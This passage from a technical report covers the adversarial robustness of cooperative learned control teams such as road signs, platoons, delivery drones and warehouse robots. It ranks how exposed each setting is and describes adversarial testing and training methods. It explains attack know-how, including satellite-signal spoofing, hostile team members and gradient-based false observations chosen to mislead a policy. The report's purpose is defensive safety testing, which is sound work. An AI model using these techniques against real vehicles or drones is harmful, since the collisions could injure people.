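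Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph based on nearby measurements of traffic speed and density. The controllers choose in order, starting with the one farthest down the road, and each receives the limit chosen by the one just ahead. This lets them warn drivers of a queue in steps. The researchers trained the shared policy in simulation with only eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch.

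Several fixed rules can overrule the policy. One prevents a sign from showing a limit more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign ahead, and others keep limits close to actual traffic speeds and below the legal maximum. Software at the traffic management centre checks the limits again before posting them.

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choice goes unchanged up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes ten signs with a lower maximum limit, where a fixed rule constantly corrects the policy in free-flowing traffic. For all the signs together, their first report gives 81.3% westbound and 87.3% eastbound. Even without the ten signs, the rules changed about 13% of eastbound choices in the afternoon peak, so a daily average can hide how often a learned policy needs correction at busy times.

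The rule about neighbouring signs would limit the effect of false readings from one sensor. If the sign at the back of a queue shows 30 mph, the one before it can't show more than 40, whatever its own sensor reports. But the rules and the policy use the same roadside measurements, so false readings from several neighbouring sensors could keep both from detecting a queue, leaving drivers without a warning. The checks at the traffic centre would not catch this if the false limits were consistent with one another.

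Even then, drivers would decide how fast to go. The researchers expected few to obey the signs and assumed 5% compliance in training. In a preliminary comparison, the crash rate was 26% lower than the year before, and the rate of secondary crashes was 50% lower. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but there is no sign in it that the system has made the road more dangerous.

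The Interstate 24 signs show that a transport agency can deploy a cooperative learned policy constrained by fixed rules. Because the signs don't move, they provide no evidence about collisions between team members.

### Platoons and coordinated junctions

Platoons, lines of vehicles that use automatic control to drive close together, would be much more exposed than either Interstate 24 system. They rely on a radio link to keep gaps that would be too short without it, and any driver can cut in or brake in front of them. A collision could hurt anyone in the vehicles. A platoon can stop, but if one vehicle stops suddenly, vehicles behind it may crash.

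Massow and colleagues used a hand-designed controller to keep production cars less than 3 m apart. Learned cooperation in a platoon still appears to be limited to simulation, so its exposure is currently low only because nobody is known to depend on it.

Vehicles at coordinated junctions would agree on a crossing order and could do without traffic lights. The closest physical evidence comes from small-scale laboratory vehicles. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 report cites an experiment in which researchers transferred a policy from simulation to a scaled testbed with a roundabout. Adding random noise to observations and actions during training cut travel time by 5% compared with training without it. In later work, training the policy against an adversary gave better results than adding noise. Both studies concern transfer from simulation to hardware, and neither measured how often an attacker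 could cause a crash.

The full-sized version is still simulated, as in the junctions that Zhu and colleagues and Xu and Alrifaee used. Such a system would save time mainly by letting vehicles cross soon after one another. A car at 14 m/s (50 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay needs about 23 m to stop, or 1.7 s of travel at that speed. If the system schedules vehicles less than 1.7 s apart and a hostile vehicle stops in the junction, the next one can't stop in time.

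A vehicle can stop safely before it enters a junction, but if it stops halfway across, it may block someone else's path. Pedestrians and ordinary cars outside the team can also come near. Junctions therefore resemble platoons in most respects, though speeds are usually lower.

### Delivery drones

Delivery drones already fly over cities. According to Zongo and colleagues, Wing and Zipline have permission from the US aviation regulator to make deliveries beyond their operators' sight. Wing announced in June 2026 that it would extend its service with Walmart to seven more cities. This doesn't show that either company uses a cooperative learned policy to keep its drones apart, and Zongo and colleagues tested their policy only in simulation.

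In the system that Zongo and colleagues describe, each drone works out its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it to the others. Airliners can check such reports with radar, but small drones have no equivalent, so they depend more heavily on the satellite signals. One source of interference can therefore corrupt both a drone's own position and its picture of all the traffic around it. Zongo and colleagues cite field demonstrations in which false satellite signals misled drones in 5% to 40% of attempts, though those figures are for drones in general, not for teams that run learned policies.

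Wide spacing between drones helps prevent collisions, but position errors near tall buildings can be large enough to eliminate that margin. Drones that can change only their speed then have few ways to recover.

A failing aircraft also can't pull over and stop, as Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026). It has to find a landing place, judge the danger to people there and reach it, possibly while a fault is already affecting its control. Mejias and Roberts argue that industry and regulators focus far more on preventing failures than on what happens after one. In a team that runs learned policies, the emergency landing may depend on the position data that an adversary has corrupted.

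### What happened at Vivid Sydney

Mejias and Roberts wrote their article in response to a failure on 25 May 2026, when drones began to fall from a display over Cockle Bay at the Vivid Sydney festival. About 1,000 drones took part, according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. Australia's transport accident investigator, ATSB (2026), reports that 89 were lost and no one was injured.

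The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in the radio-frequency environment after take-off. It told SBS News that the change had made the drones' positions less accurate, and that a number of them had started landing automatically in response. Those that reached the edge of the permitted area shut down their motors and fell. The problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off, so a clean radio survey on the ground would not have been enough to prevent it.

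Accounts differ on how close the drones came to people. Skymagic said none left the safety boundary, but in Nelson (2026), *Earth-Bound*, a witness describes drones smashing onto a concrete marina and falling within metres of his companions. Both accounts could be true if spectators stood close to the boundary. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

The failure does not appear to have been an attack. DroneXL (2026) reports that Skymagic stressed the interference was not deliberate. The company's head of operations later said that early indications showed no foul play, although the company was still considering all possibilities. ATSB opened an investigation and expected to complete it in the last quarter of 2026.

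Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned policy was involved. ATSB's summary doesn't explain how the drones' paths were determined, but its final report may. Show drones normally follow preprogrammed routes. Flight Safety Australia's *Drone flyer diary* describes an earlier Sydney display that used such routes, and Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* treats drones that adapt their own movements as a future possibility.

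Vivid Sydney is therefore evidence about shared signals and fallback manoeuvres, not cooperative learning. One change in the radio environment affected many drones at once. The fallback kept most of them away from the crowd by dropping them into the harbour, but the same manoeuvre over a street could kill someone.

### A drone show that did end in mid-air collisions

The accounts of Vivid Sydney describe drones hitting water and the ground, but not one another. Drones did collide with one another at a Melbourne show on 14 July 2023, which ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* reconstructs. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the harbour, and divers recovered 236.

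Wind caused this failure. The drones were built for winds of up to 8 m/s, but encountered winds more than twice that speed on the way to the show area. The pilot didn't know that the control software displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no warning when the wind exceeded the limit.

Each drone followed its own timed route, with a minimum separation of about 1.5 m. None had sensors for avoiding its neighbours, so the formation was safe only while every drone kept to its route and timing. The control station raised its "too far" warning when a drone was more than 0.8 m from its planned position. Two neighbours that each drifted 0.75 m towards the other could therefore touch before either triggered that warning.

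The failure spread faster than the crew could respond. Fifteen seconds after the first take-offs, 45 drones reported errors. About 30 seconds later, the swarm began to move towards the show area. Within another 30 seconds, more than half of the drones showed errors. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second reached every drone still connected, but less than a minute later the control station began to lose contact with almost 400 of them.

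There was no safe way to stop the whole swarm. Drones that the wind was already pushing away could not hold position, and sending all the drones back to the launch site would probably have caused more collisions because they couldn't detect one another. An operator can have several fallback manoeuvres without having one that works for every member at once.

ATSB also checked whether someone had sent the drones false satellite signals. The positions on the control station's map matched those in security camera footage, which would not have happened if the drones' receivers had accepted false signals. The Melbourne collisions involved neither an adversary nor a learned policy, but they show how quickly a disturbance that affects every member can overwhelm a tightly spaced team.

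### Military swarms, mines and ports

Armed forces disclose little about how their drone swarms choose movements. Public evidence does not establish whether any swarm in service relies on a cooperative learned policy, let alone whether that policy has final control over the drones' movements. The learned evader and its ally drew pursuing drones into collisions in a research demonstration.

Military drone swarms would be more exposed to attack than any civilian deployment. An opponent wants the swarm to fail, can often get near it, and may have the equipment to disrupt both satellite positioning and radio. The opponent may also recover crashed drones and study their policies. The harm from a collision depends on whether the drones carry weapons and what is below them.

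Mines and container ports have used driverless vehicles for years, usually under central systems that assign routes and control access to shared stretches of road. No cooperative learned policy appears to direct their movements. Fences keep most outsiders away, and the vehicles can stop if they have enough room, but workers in ordinary vehicles often share the site.

The main concern at a mine is vehicle mass. If two loaded 400-tonne haul trucks collided at a closing speed of 10 m/s, they would release 10 MJ, about 17 times the energy of the worst road collision calculated earlier. Even a small chance of collision can therefore mean serious exposure if anyone is in a nearby vehicle.

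### No recorded attack on a fielded learned team

There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately trying to cause collisions within a deployed team that runs learned policies. The closest real incident is the Hong Kong drone show that lost drones to jammed satellite signals, though those drones were probably not running a learned policy.

This absence is weak evidence of safety. Few fielded teams run cooperative learned policies, and the best-documented one is a set of road signs. Investigators could also miss an attack. The ATSB's comparison of logged and filmed positions would reveal false satellite data, but if a hostile member misled its teammates only through its movements, the logs would match the video.

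### The ranking

The answers for each setting follow. If a setting has no learned team in service, its answers describe the present system or the most likely design.

| Setting | Learned policy has last word? | Corruptible shared signal? | Outsiders near? | Spacing below safe gap? | People within reach? | Safe way to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse floors | Probably not | Positions and central commands | Rarely | Depends on speed and load | Staff, at some sites | Usually |
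| Highway fleets and platoons | No, in the Interstate 24 systems | Traffic data; radio link in platoons | Yes | Yes, in platoons if the link fails | Yes | Only if followers have room |
| Coordinated junctions | Not in service | Positions and radio messages | Yes | Likely, if crossings are close together | Yes | Before entering |
| Delivery drones | No evidence that it does | Broadcast satellite positions | Yes | Possible with large position errors | Yes, below | No easy one |
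| Drone shows | No sign of a learned policy | Satellite positions and radio | By radio, if not in person | Yes, if positions drift | Kept at a distance | Not for a whole swarm |
| Military swarms | Unknown | Satellite positions and radio | Yes | Unknown | Often | Not for aircraft |
| Mines and ports | No sign of a learned policy | Positions and site radio | Rarely | Depends on site rules | Some workers | Usually |

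Two rankings follow from this. The first covers the systems as they work today, mostly under hand-written rules. The second assumes that a cooperative learned policy has final control over motion, with nothing else about the setting changed. Both rankings are judgements, and the order of adjacent settings is uncertain.

| Setting | Cooperative reinforcement learning | Exposure today | Exposure with more learned authority |
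|---|---|---|---|
| Highway fleets and platoons | In service for signs; individually trained controllers tried on 100 cars; platoons simulated | 5 | 1 |
| Coordinated junctions | Simulated, with tests on small laboratory vehicles | None in service | 2 |
| Military swarms | Not publicly established | Not ranked | 3 |
| Delivery drones | Simulated | 2 | 4 |
| Mines and ports | No public sign of use | 3 | 5 |
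| Warehouse floors | Simulated; DeepFleet forecasts movement | 4 | 6 |
| Drone shows | No public sign of use | 1 | 7 |

Drone shows rank first today because wind brought down most of one fleet and apparently accidental interference brought down about 9% of another. An adversary would only need to recreate that interference. Exclusion zones and light aircraft limit the harm, and neither Australian failure injured anyone. Delivery drones fly much farther apart, but over people who have not agreed to take part. Mines rank above warehouses because of the energy involved, although a warehouse with many staff on the robot floor could rank higher. Today's highway entry refers to the signs, since the 100-car experiment was a trial and drivers can still ignore a bad limit.

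The order changes when learned policies gain more control. Platoons move to the top because they carry passengers at high speed with short gaps, they use a communication link that an adversary can block, and a following vehicle's policy may have learned to follow without caution. Junctions have most of the same weaknesses at lower speeds, and might rank first where many people cross on foot. Military swarms would probably be the easiest to attack, but collisions between unarmed drones away from people would mainly destroy equipment.

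Drone shows rank last because their drones have little need to choose their own paths and the operator can keep the public away. The warehouse ranks low only as long as people can stay off the floor and robots have room to brake. If an operator removed the controller that reserves space and let the public walk among heavy robots, the warehouse would rank near the junctions.

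## Testing the team with an adversary before release

An exposure ranking can't establish whether a particular team will crash. To find out, the developer has to attack the team under controlled conditions, in this order:

1. Run the team without an adversary and record its collisions.
2. Fix the attack budget in writing.
3. Train several test adversaries in simulation.
4. Replay the worst cases on hardware at low energy.
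5. Repair the weaknesses.
6. Retest with newly trained adversaries.

### Collisions that need no adversary

Suppose the four warehouse robots collide in 5% of runs when the north robot is hostile and in 2% when it behaves normally. The attack then accounts for only three percentage points. The other two points are coordination failures, which need a different fix.

Coordination failures can be rare, so testing from random starting positions finds them slowly. In November 2026 Gross and colleagues published DisQ, a method for choosing starting positions that are more likely to reveal failures. It works on team members trained by Q-learning, in which each member's network estimates the total reward that would follow each of its possible actions. The highest of these is the member's value estimate. Because the members share a reward, their value estimates should roughly agree.

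In the paper's example, one member's estimate is 100 and another's is 20 in the same situation. The difference suggests that at least one of them has misjudged it. For a whole team, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs,

D(s) = Σ |Vⁱ(s) − Vʲ(s)|,

where Vⁱ is member i's value estimate. If three of the warehouse robots had estimates of 100 and the fourth had 20, D would be 240. DisQ runs a test only if D at the start exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from 25 trial runs so that about one start in ten would qualify. Checking a start takes one calculation per network and no simulation.

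The researchers tested DisQ on simulated games and counted a run as a failure if its reward fell in roughly the lowest 5% for that team. In one game, one team member has to tell another which landmark to visit. When the members were trained separately, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs. DisQ, combined with a search that recombines the most harmful starting positions, found 1,008 in 4,444 runs.

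It did not always help. In a landmark-covering task with three members that shared one network, random starts failed 5.0% of the time and random starts filtered by DisQ only 3.4%. DisQ also has several built-in limits:

- It checks only the start of a run. In a two-member version of the landmark task with separately trained members, 59.5% of failures developed a large disagreement only later.
- Some failures involve no large disagreement at all. In one version of a zombie-fighting game, that was true of 85.4% of them.
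- It needs a separate value estimate from each member. Many training methods use one shared critic, or none.
- It is unreliable on poorly trained policies, whose value estimates are still inaccurate.

DisQ is useful for finding failures, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exist. It deliberately starts runs from unusual conditions, so the tester should keep the collision rate from those runs separate from the rate in ordinary runs.

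To separate provoked collisions from coordination failures, the tester can rerun each test that ended in a crash from the same start, with the hostile member back on its normal policy. If the crash still happens, the adversary wasn't necessary to cause it. Where chance affects the outcome, the tester should run both versions many times and compare the crash rates.

### Why reward alone misleads

Gross and colleagues also checked how well low reward predicts collisions in the landmark-covering task. When team members shared a network, they collided in 22.1% of the low-reward runs and 15.9% of the others. When they were trained separately, they collided in 47.6% of the low-reward runs and 21.7% of the others.

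Low-reward runs were more likely to contain a collision, but there were far fewer of them. Out of 1,000 runs with a shared network, about 11 of the 50 low-reward runs would contain a collision, compared with about 151 of the other 950. A tester who reviewed only the low-reward runs would miss about 93% of the runs with a collision, or about 90% if the team members were trained separately.

### Fixing the attack budget

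The budget should list the entry points, the number of members the adversary reaches, whether it can switch between them, how far it can alter data, for how long, and what it knows. The tester should fix these limits before training any adversary. Otherwise the tester can too easily shrink the budget until the team passes.

Each entry point needs its own test. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. They disturbed observations, actions or the environment in 13 ways. Teams that withstood one type of disturbance did not reliably withstand another. Resistance to a small disturbance of every member (a budget of 0.1) also did not carry over to a larger disturbance of one member (0.2). The study measured reward, so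 it doesn't establish how collisions would vary, but it gives good reason to test a team against hostile movement even if it has passed a test with false readings.

For each entry point, the tester should try several budgets, such as position errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m. Larger alterations don't always do more harm, so a team that passes at 0.4 m may still fail at 0.2 m.

### Keeping collisions preventable

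The tester should give the adversary's simulated robot the same top speed, acceleration, braking and turning limits as the real machine. Without these limits, the adversary will tend to cause crashes that no policy could prevent, because those are the easiest to cause, and the tester will learn nothing about the policy from them. For example, suppose the simulator lets the north robot jump into the junction instantly when the east robot is 2 m away. The east robot needs 3 m to stop, so it will crash whatever its policy does.

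In the 2021 ARC study, Kuutti and colleagues kept the hostile lead car's speed between 12 and 30 m/s and its acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s², which left a competent follower plenty of room. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s on the study's most slippery road and the leader brakes to 12 m/s, a follower that reacts after 0.5 s gets about 23 m closer before their speeds match. The follower's target gap at 30 m/s was 60 m.

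Limits on the adversary can also be too tight. A real hostile car can stop, so a test in which the leader never drops below 12 m/s may miss failures that a slower leader would cause. Even a realistic adversary can cause crashes that no controller could avoid, so the tester should also check whether each collision was avoidable.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a collision was preventable. The check keeps the adversary's path fixed and replaces the tested car's response with that of a model of a careful and competent driver, taken from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the crash, the collision was preventable.

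By this standard, only 7.3% to 44.8% of the collisions from three other test methods were preventable. Those methods also made the hostile car exceed physical limits in 13% to 73% of time steps. The researchers' own method, CARS, limited the hostile car to plausible movements, and 88.7% of its collisions were preventable. A large collision count from a poorly limited adversary may therefore be weak evidence about the team.

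Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on the reference driver. Of the CARS collisions, 73.8% were preventable under all three driver models that Xiao and colleagues tried, and 97.8% under at least one. The main model brakes but never steers, so it may class some avoidable collisions as unavoidable. The study tested one simulated car against one adversary at a time. For a team, a tester could replace each colliding member in turn with the reference driver, then all the healthy members together. If only replacing them all avoids the crash, the team could have prevented it, but neither colliding member could have alone.

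Simpler rules are less reliable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) classes a collision as avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

which is about 50 m at 25 m/s. Because one such moment is enough, a car with an open road at the start of a run passes the test even if a hostile car later cuts in just ahead of it. The paper describes the result as weak evidence. *SaFeR* (2026) builds the limit into the search instead, by keeping the adversary to situations from which a collision is not inevitable.

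### Training several adversaries

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, developed the test method that ARC later used. They compared two simulated car-following policies, one trained by imitating a driver and one by reinforcement learning. Neither collided in ten hours of ordinary tests, which included emergency manoeuvres. The imitation policy looked safer because its smallest gap was 23.8 m, compared with 7.8 m for the reinforcement learning policy.

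The researchers then trained 20 adversaries against each policy, for 2,500 runs per adversary. The imitation policy collided 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning policy 16 times, the reverse of their ranking in the ordinary tests.

Each adversary tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, and different adversaries found different ways, so a tester with only one adversary would have seen only some of them. One repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was approaching quickly, then braked hard. Another first slowed both cars, accelerated to top speed, and braked as the follower was catching up. Both exploited the same flaw in the imitation policy, which kept accelerating to close a large gap even when the leader was already slowing down.

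Some weaknesses took many runs to find. With the reinforcement-learning policy, the first collision in one speed range came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 runs, so a tester who stopped at 2,000 might have recorded none.

At the warehouse junction, each of the four robots should take a turn as the adversary, because the learned crossing order gives each one a different role. Three training runs per robot would produce 12 adversaries for hostile movement alone. Their score should count preventable collisions, and methods such as AMI and MinMax should guide the search for harmful movements and false readings. Training should continue until the adversaries stop improving.

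### Replaying the worst cases on hardware

A collision in simulation may be an artifact of the simulator. A simple check is to rerun the scenario in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect if it occurs in all three of the study's simulators. But a failure that occurs in only one may still be real if that simulator is the most accurate, so the tester should check it on hardware before discarding it.

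For that check, the tester can introduce false readings or messages in the team's own software and keep people out of the area. Halving the robots' speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter, but it also changes the conflict, because the east robot needs 3 m to stop from 2 m/s and only 1 m from 1 m/s. The tester should therefore simulate the slower version too and compare the hardware result with the simulated one.

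Testers can also drive a real machine at full speed towards a virtual obstacle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this with a small laboratory car. They compared four set-ups and counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The modular system in the table uses separate components for sensing and planning, while the end-to-end system is one network that turns camera images into driving commands.

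| Driving system and course | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Real car and real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult course | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult course | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 failed | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

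Simulation missed real failures in two cases and predicted failures that did not occur in another. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data produced the same number of failures as the real course each time. The numbers are small, and the experiment used one car with no adversary or team, but it suggests that tests could use a virtual partner in place of the robot most likely to be hit.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and cautioned that physical tests on a scaled-down car are not enough on their own to show how a full-size car will behave.

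### Repairing and retesting

Repairing the team's policy changes it, so the earlier test results no longer apply. The old adversary is a poor test of the repair, because the new policy may have learned to counter only that adversary.

ARC shows how large this effect can be. Kuutti and colleagues trained an imitation policy further against hostile lead cars, using several versions of the training. They then trained five new adversaries against each resulting policy. The table gives the average number of collisions per adversary over its 2,500 training runs.

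| Further training of the follower | Collisions in ordinary driving | Collisions with a new adversary | Average gap in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 2.0 s |
| Against one fixed adversary | 55 | 2,490 | 3.3 s |
| Against one fixed adversary, with no penalty for abandoning its original driving style | 0 | 0 | 21.1 s |
| Against one adversary that also kept learning | 0 | 1,150 | 2.0 s |
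| Against 25 adversaries that also kept learning | 0 | 78 | 2.0 s |

Training against one fixed adversary made the policy much worse. Retesting with that same adversary would probably not have revealed the problem, because the policy had adapted to it. The policy with no collisions avoided them by staying an average of 585 m behind the leader. A robot at the warehouse could similarly avoid collisions by never entering the junction, so a retest should also record how much work the team gets done.

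The best usable policy reduced collisions by 90%, but new adversaries could still make it crash. Its 78 collisions include those from early runs, when each adversary was still learning, so a fully trained adversary might cause collisions more often. All these results come from simulation, and the follower was not part of a cooperative team.

Confirming a small improvement takes many runs. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs of each policy, under the usual statistical settings. Confirming that a repair cuts failures from 40% to 30% would take the same number.

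### What to record

| Measure | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per hour | Collisions for each member, with and without an adversary, and whether each was preventable | Gives the basic rate and identifies the members at risk |
| Lost separation | How often, and for how long, members come closer than their minimum safe distance | Near misses are usually more common than crashes, so a change shows sooner |
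| Impact speed | Closing speed at contact | Separates harmless touches from dangerous crashes |
| Filter interventions | How often the safety filter changes an action, and by how much | Frequent interventions mean that the team depends heavily on the filter |
| Smallest budget that causes a collision | The fewest members, smallest alteration and shortest attack that led to a crash | Allows comparison with what a real adversary could do |

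There may be more than one smallest budget. For example, either a 0.4 m position error in one robot or 0.1 m errors in two robots could lead to a crash, and the tester should report both. These are only the smallest budgets that the search found, and a better adversary might cause a crash with a smaller one.

### What 1,000 runs without a collision prove

If the true probability of a collision in one run is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

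p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.3%. That would still allow about three collisions a day at a junction where an adversary could attack 1,000 crossings daily. Hardware tests usually involve fewer runs, and *Physical AI* gives bounds of 5.8% after 50 runs and 13.9% after 20.

If k collisions occur in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound is the per-run collision probability at which k or fewer collisions would occur 5% of the time. With one collision in 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.47%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this method to learned policies.

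The bound holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the tester runs each of 20 starting layouts 50 times. If the policies are fixed and the simulator has no randomness, every run of a given layout ends the same way, so the 1,000 runs contain only 20 separate results and the bound is 13.9%.

The test result also applies only to the adversaries and conditions tested. A team that passes on dry floors may still fail on wet ones, and runs that never present a backdoor's trigger can't rule out the backdoor. Similarly, 1,000 runs with one adversary don't limit what another might do. If ten independently trained adversaries all fail to cause a collision, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that another one, trained in the same way, would succeed. For five adversaries, the bound is 45%. Once an adversary has had enough runs, training new ones is more useful than running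 it again.

The tester should freeze both the team and the adversary, then collect these figures in fresh runs. Runs from the search don't qualify because the adversary was still changing and the search may have favoured unusual starting conditions.

### How a vulnerable team can pass

A weak adversary can miss a serious flaw. The first search tool in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* found harmful position errors in about half of the simulated missions under the Vicsek controller, but in none under the Olfati-Saber controller. The improved tool found them in 86.5% of the Olfati-Saber missions. The first tool had incorrectly estimated which drones influenced one another, and its search could overshoot the harmful errors.

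An adversary may be weak if it does no better than random movements or noise, if it is still improving when training stops, or if separate training runs give very different results. The tester can also plant a known flaw in a copy of the team, such as a half-second delay in the east robot's braking, and check that the adversary finds it. The copy should otherwise match the tested team, because an adversary can find flaws in one controller and miss them in another. The first swarm tool would have passed this check on the Vicsek controller but still missed every weakness in the other controller.

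Even a strong adversary can miss a flaw if the simulator is inaccurate. In the laboratory-car experiment, the simulated car's braking distance was on average about 12% shorter than the real car's. If a simulator shortened the warehouse robots' braking distance by the same proportion, an east robot 2.8 m from the junction would stop just in time in simulation, but the real robot would enter the junction at about 0.6 m/s.

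Sensors can be a larger problem than brakes. The modular system completed eight simulated runs without failure, but a perception fault that didn't appear in simulation made the real car fail half the time. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it had no failures in simulation or on the real car. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing sensors or hardware timing.

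A simulator is inaccurate if its braking distances, delays, sensor readings or collision rate without an attack differ from those measured on hardware. Replaying only simulated crashes on hardware would miss failures that the simulator does not reproduce, so the hardware tests should also include near misses and some runs that looked safe in simulation.

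## Training the policy to withstand interference

When a test adversary makes the team crash, the developer can add similar adversaries to the training simulator, a method called adversarial training. The team then practises its task under attack and can learn responses that ordinary training never rewarded. At the warehouse junction, for example, if the north robot sometimes misbehaved during training, the east robot could learn to slow down as a precaution.

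### A game between the team and its adversary

The usual version is a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the team loses:

max over π of [ min over φ of E( Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ) ].

Here π is the team's joint policy and φ is the adversary's policy, which has to stay within the attack budget. The goal is to find the π that scores best under the worst attack. Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks, so developers approximate it, for example by training the adversary for a while and then the team. They have to choose the adversary's objective, how strong it is and how often it acts.

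In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that a zero-sum game suits driving poorly. A driving reward usually covers speed and comfort as well as safety, so an adversary that minimises it may make the car slow or jerky rather than causing a crash. They also criticise adversaries that pick the most harmful alteration at each step without planning ahead, because several small errors can add up to a crash. Their own adversary plans over several steps and is rewarded only for collisions, while the car keeps its ordinary reward. This is a general-sum game, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

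They tested the method on one simulated car turning left across traffic. With alterations of up to 0.05, the car trained with the new method collided in 12.8% of runs, compared with 31.8% for DARRL, an earlier robust training method, and 93.5% for SAC, a standard algorithm. With alterations of up to 0.01, the SAC-trained car collided less often, in 0.6% of runs against 4.0% for the new method. The car trained with the new method collided more often at 0.03 (25.5%) than at 0.05, another case in which a smaller alteration did more harm.

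Developers also disagree about whether the adversary should keep learning. In the ARC study, training a car against one fixed adversary made it much worse, while training it against 25 learning adversaries cut its collisions by 90%. But in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), when the attack followed the policy as it changed, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring alternatives. Ahmed therefore generated the training attacks from a frozen copy of an ordinary policy.

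The two results are compatible because a hostile car with one fixed behaviour offers much less variety than Ahmed's training. Ahmed's frozen network still produces a different alteration for each observation, and another part of the training penalises the current policy for reacting to the worst nearby reading.

### Four robots on a grid

In Ahmed's experiment, which resembles the warehouse example, four simulated robots share one policy and try to reach separate goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Each robot sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. After ordinary training, 95.8% of robots reached their goals. That fell to 2.5% under the strongest observation attack, which made alterations of up to 0.20.

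Ahmed first trained the policy on altered observations and penalised it when a small alteration changed its action probabilities. He kept the main penalty at zero early in training and then raised it gradually, so that the robots could learn the task first. The success rate under the worst attack rose to 59.2%. It rose to 77.5% after further training that rewarded the policy for keeping the same preferred action under random noise. After each stage, the success rate without an attack was within about one percentage point of its original level.

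The further training raised the success rate mainly in the worst case. The average gain over all 21 attack settings was only 2.4 percentage points. Success also depends on whether robots reach their goals, so the experiment is better evidence about jams than about crashes.

The choice of which saved policy to release also affected robustness. Selecting the one with the best ordinary performance usually gave Ahmed an early, fragile version, whereas a later version selected for its performance under attack held up much better.

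### Small drones with false positions

Zongo and colleagues applied adversarial training to the simulated delivery drones described earlier, which all share one policy. The method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary policy on accurate positions, then freeze it together with its critic, whose estimate of future reward is called the value.
2. Train a second policy. At each one-second step, its observation is accurate with probability 1 − R and altered with probability R. During training, R takes values from 0 to 0.5.
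3. Use the frozen critic to choose the alteration that lowers the estimated value most.
4. Calculate the reward from the drones' true positions, because a collision depends on where they really are.
5. Penalise the new policy for acting differently on accurate and altered observations, and for departing from the frozen policy when observations are accurate.

Step 3 would normally need a search at every step, but the researchers replace it with a formula. For small errors, the estimated value changes approximately in a straight line:

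V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + Σₖ gₖ δₖ.

S is the true situation, δₖ is the error in reading k, and gₖ is the gradient, which measures how much the value changes per unit of that reading. If each error can be at most κₖ in either direction, the worst choice is

δₖ = −κₖ · sign(gₖ), which loses about Σₖ κₖ |gₖ|.

Suppose two readings can each be wrong by 10, and the value's gradients with respect to them are 0.2 and −0.1. The adversary lowers the first reading by 10, which reduces the value by 2, and raises the second by 10, which reduces it by 1, for a total loss of 3. Random errors of the same size do less harm on average, because the four combinations of plus and minus 10 change the value by −3, −1, +1 and +3, which average to zero.

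The formula becomes less reliable as the permitted errors grow. Zongo and colleagues prove that its estimate is off by at most (L/2) Σₖ κₖ², where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. With L at 0.001, the estimated loss of 3 could be off by 0.1. If both readings could be wrong by 60, the estimated loss would be 18, but it could be off by 3.6. (A critic whose gradient jumps abruptly, like the one in the study, needs a different bound.)

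The formula is also an imperfect model of an adversary who wants a crash, because it finds the observation that the critic scores lowest, which may not be the one that leads to the most dangerous action. For example, making two converging drones look far apart could do more harm than making a safe situation look alarming.

The paper's "collision rates" measure near collisions (approaches within 100 m) over 100 simulated runs at each corruption level. The adversarially trained team had almost none until about 35% of observations were false, compared with about 25% for the ordinary team. At 95%, it had about 5 per run and the ordinary team had about 18.

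With accurate positions, the two teams were about equally safe. The training may have made the more robust team fly more slowly, but the study does not report delivery times. The penalty for departing from the frozen policy was essential, because without it near collisions were frequent even when every position was accurate.

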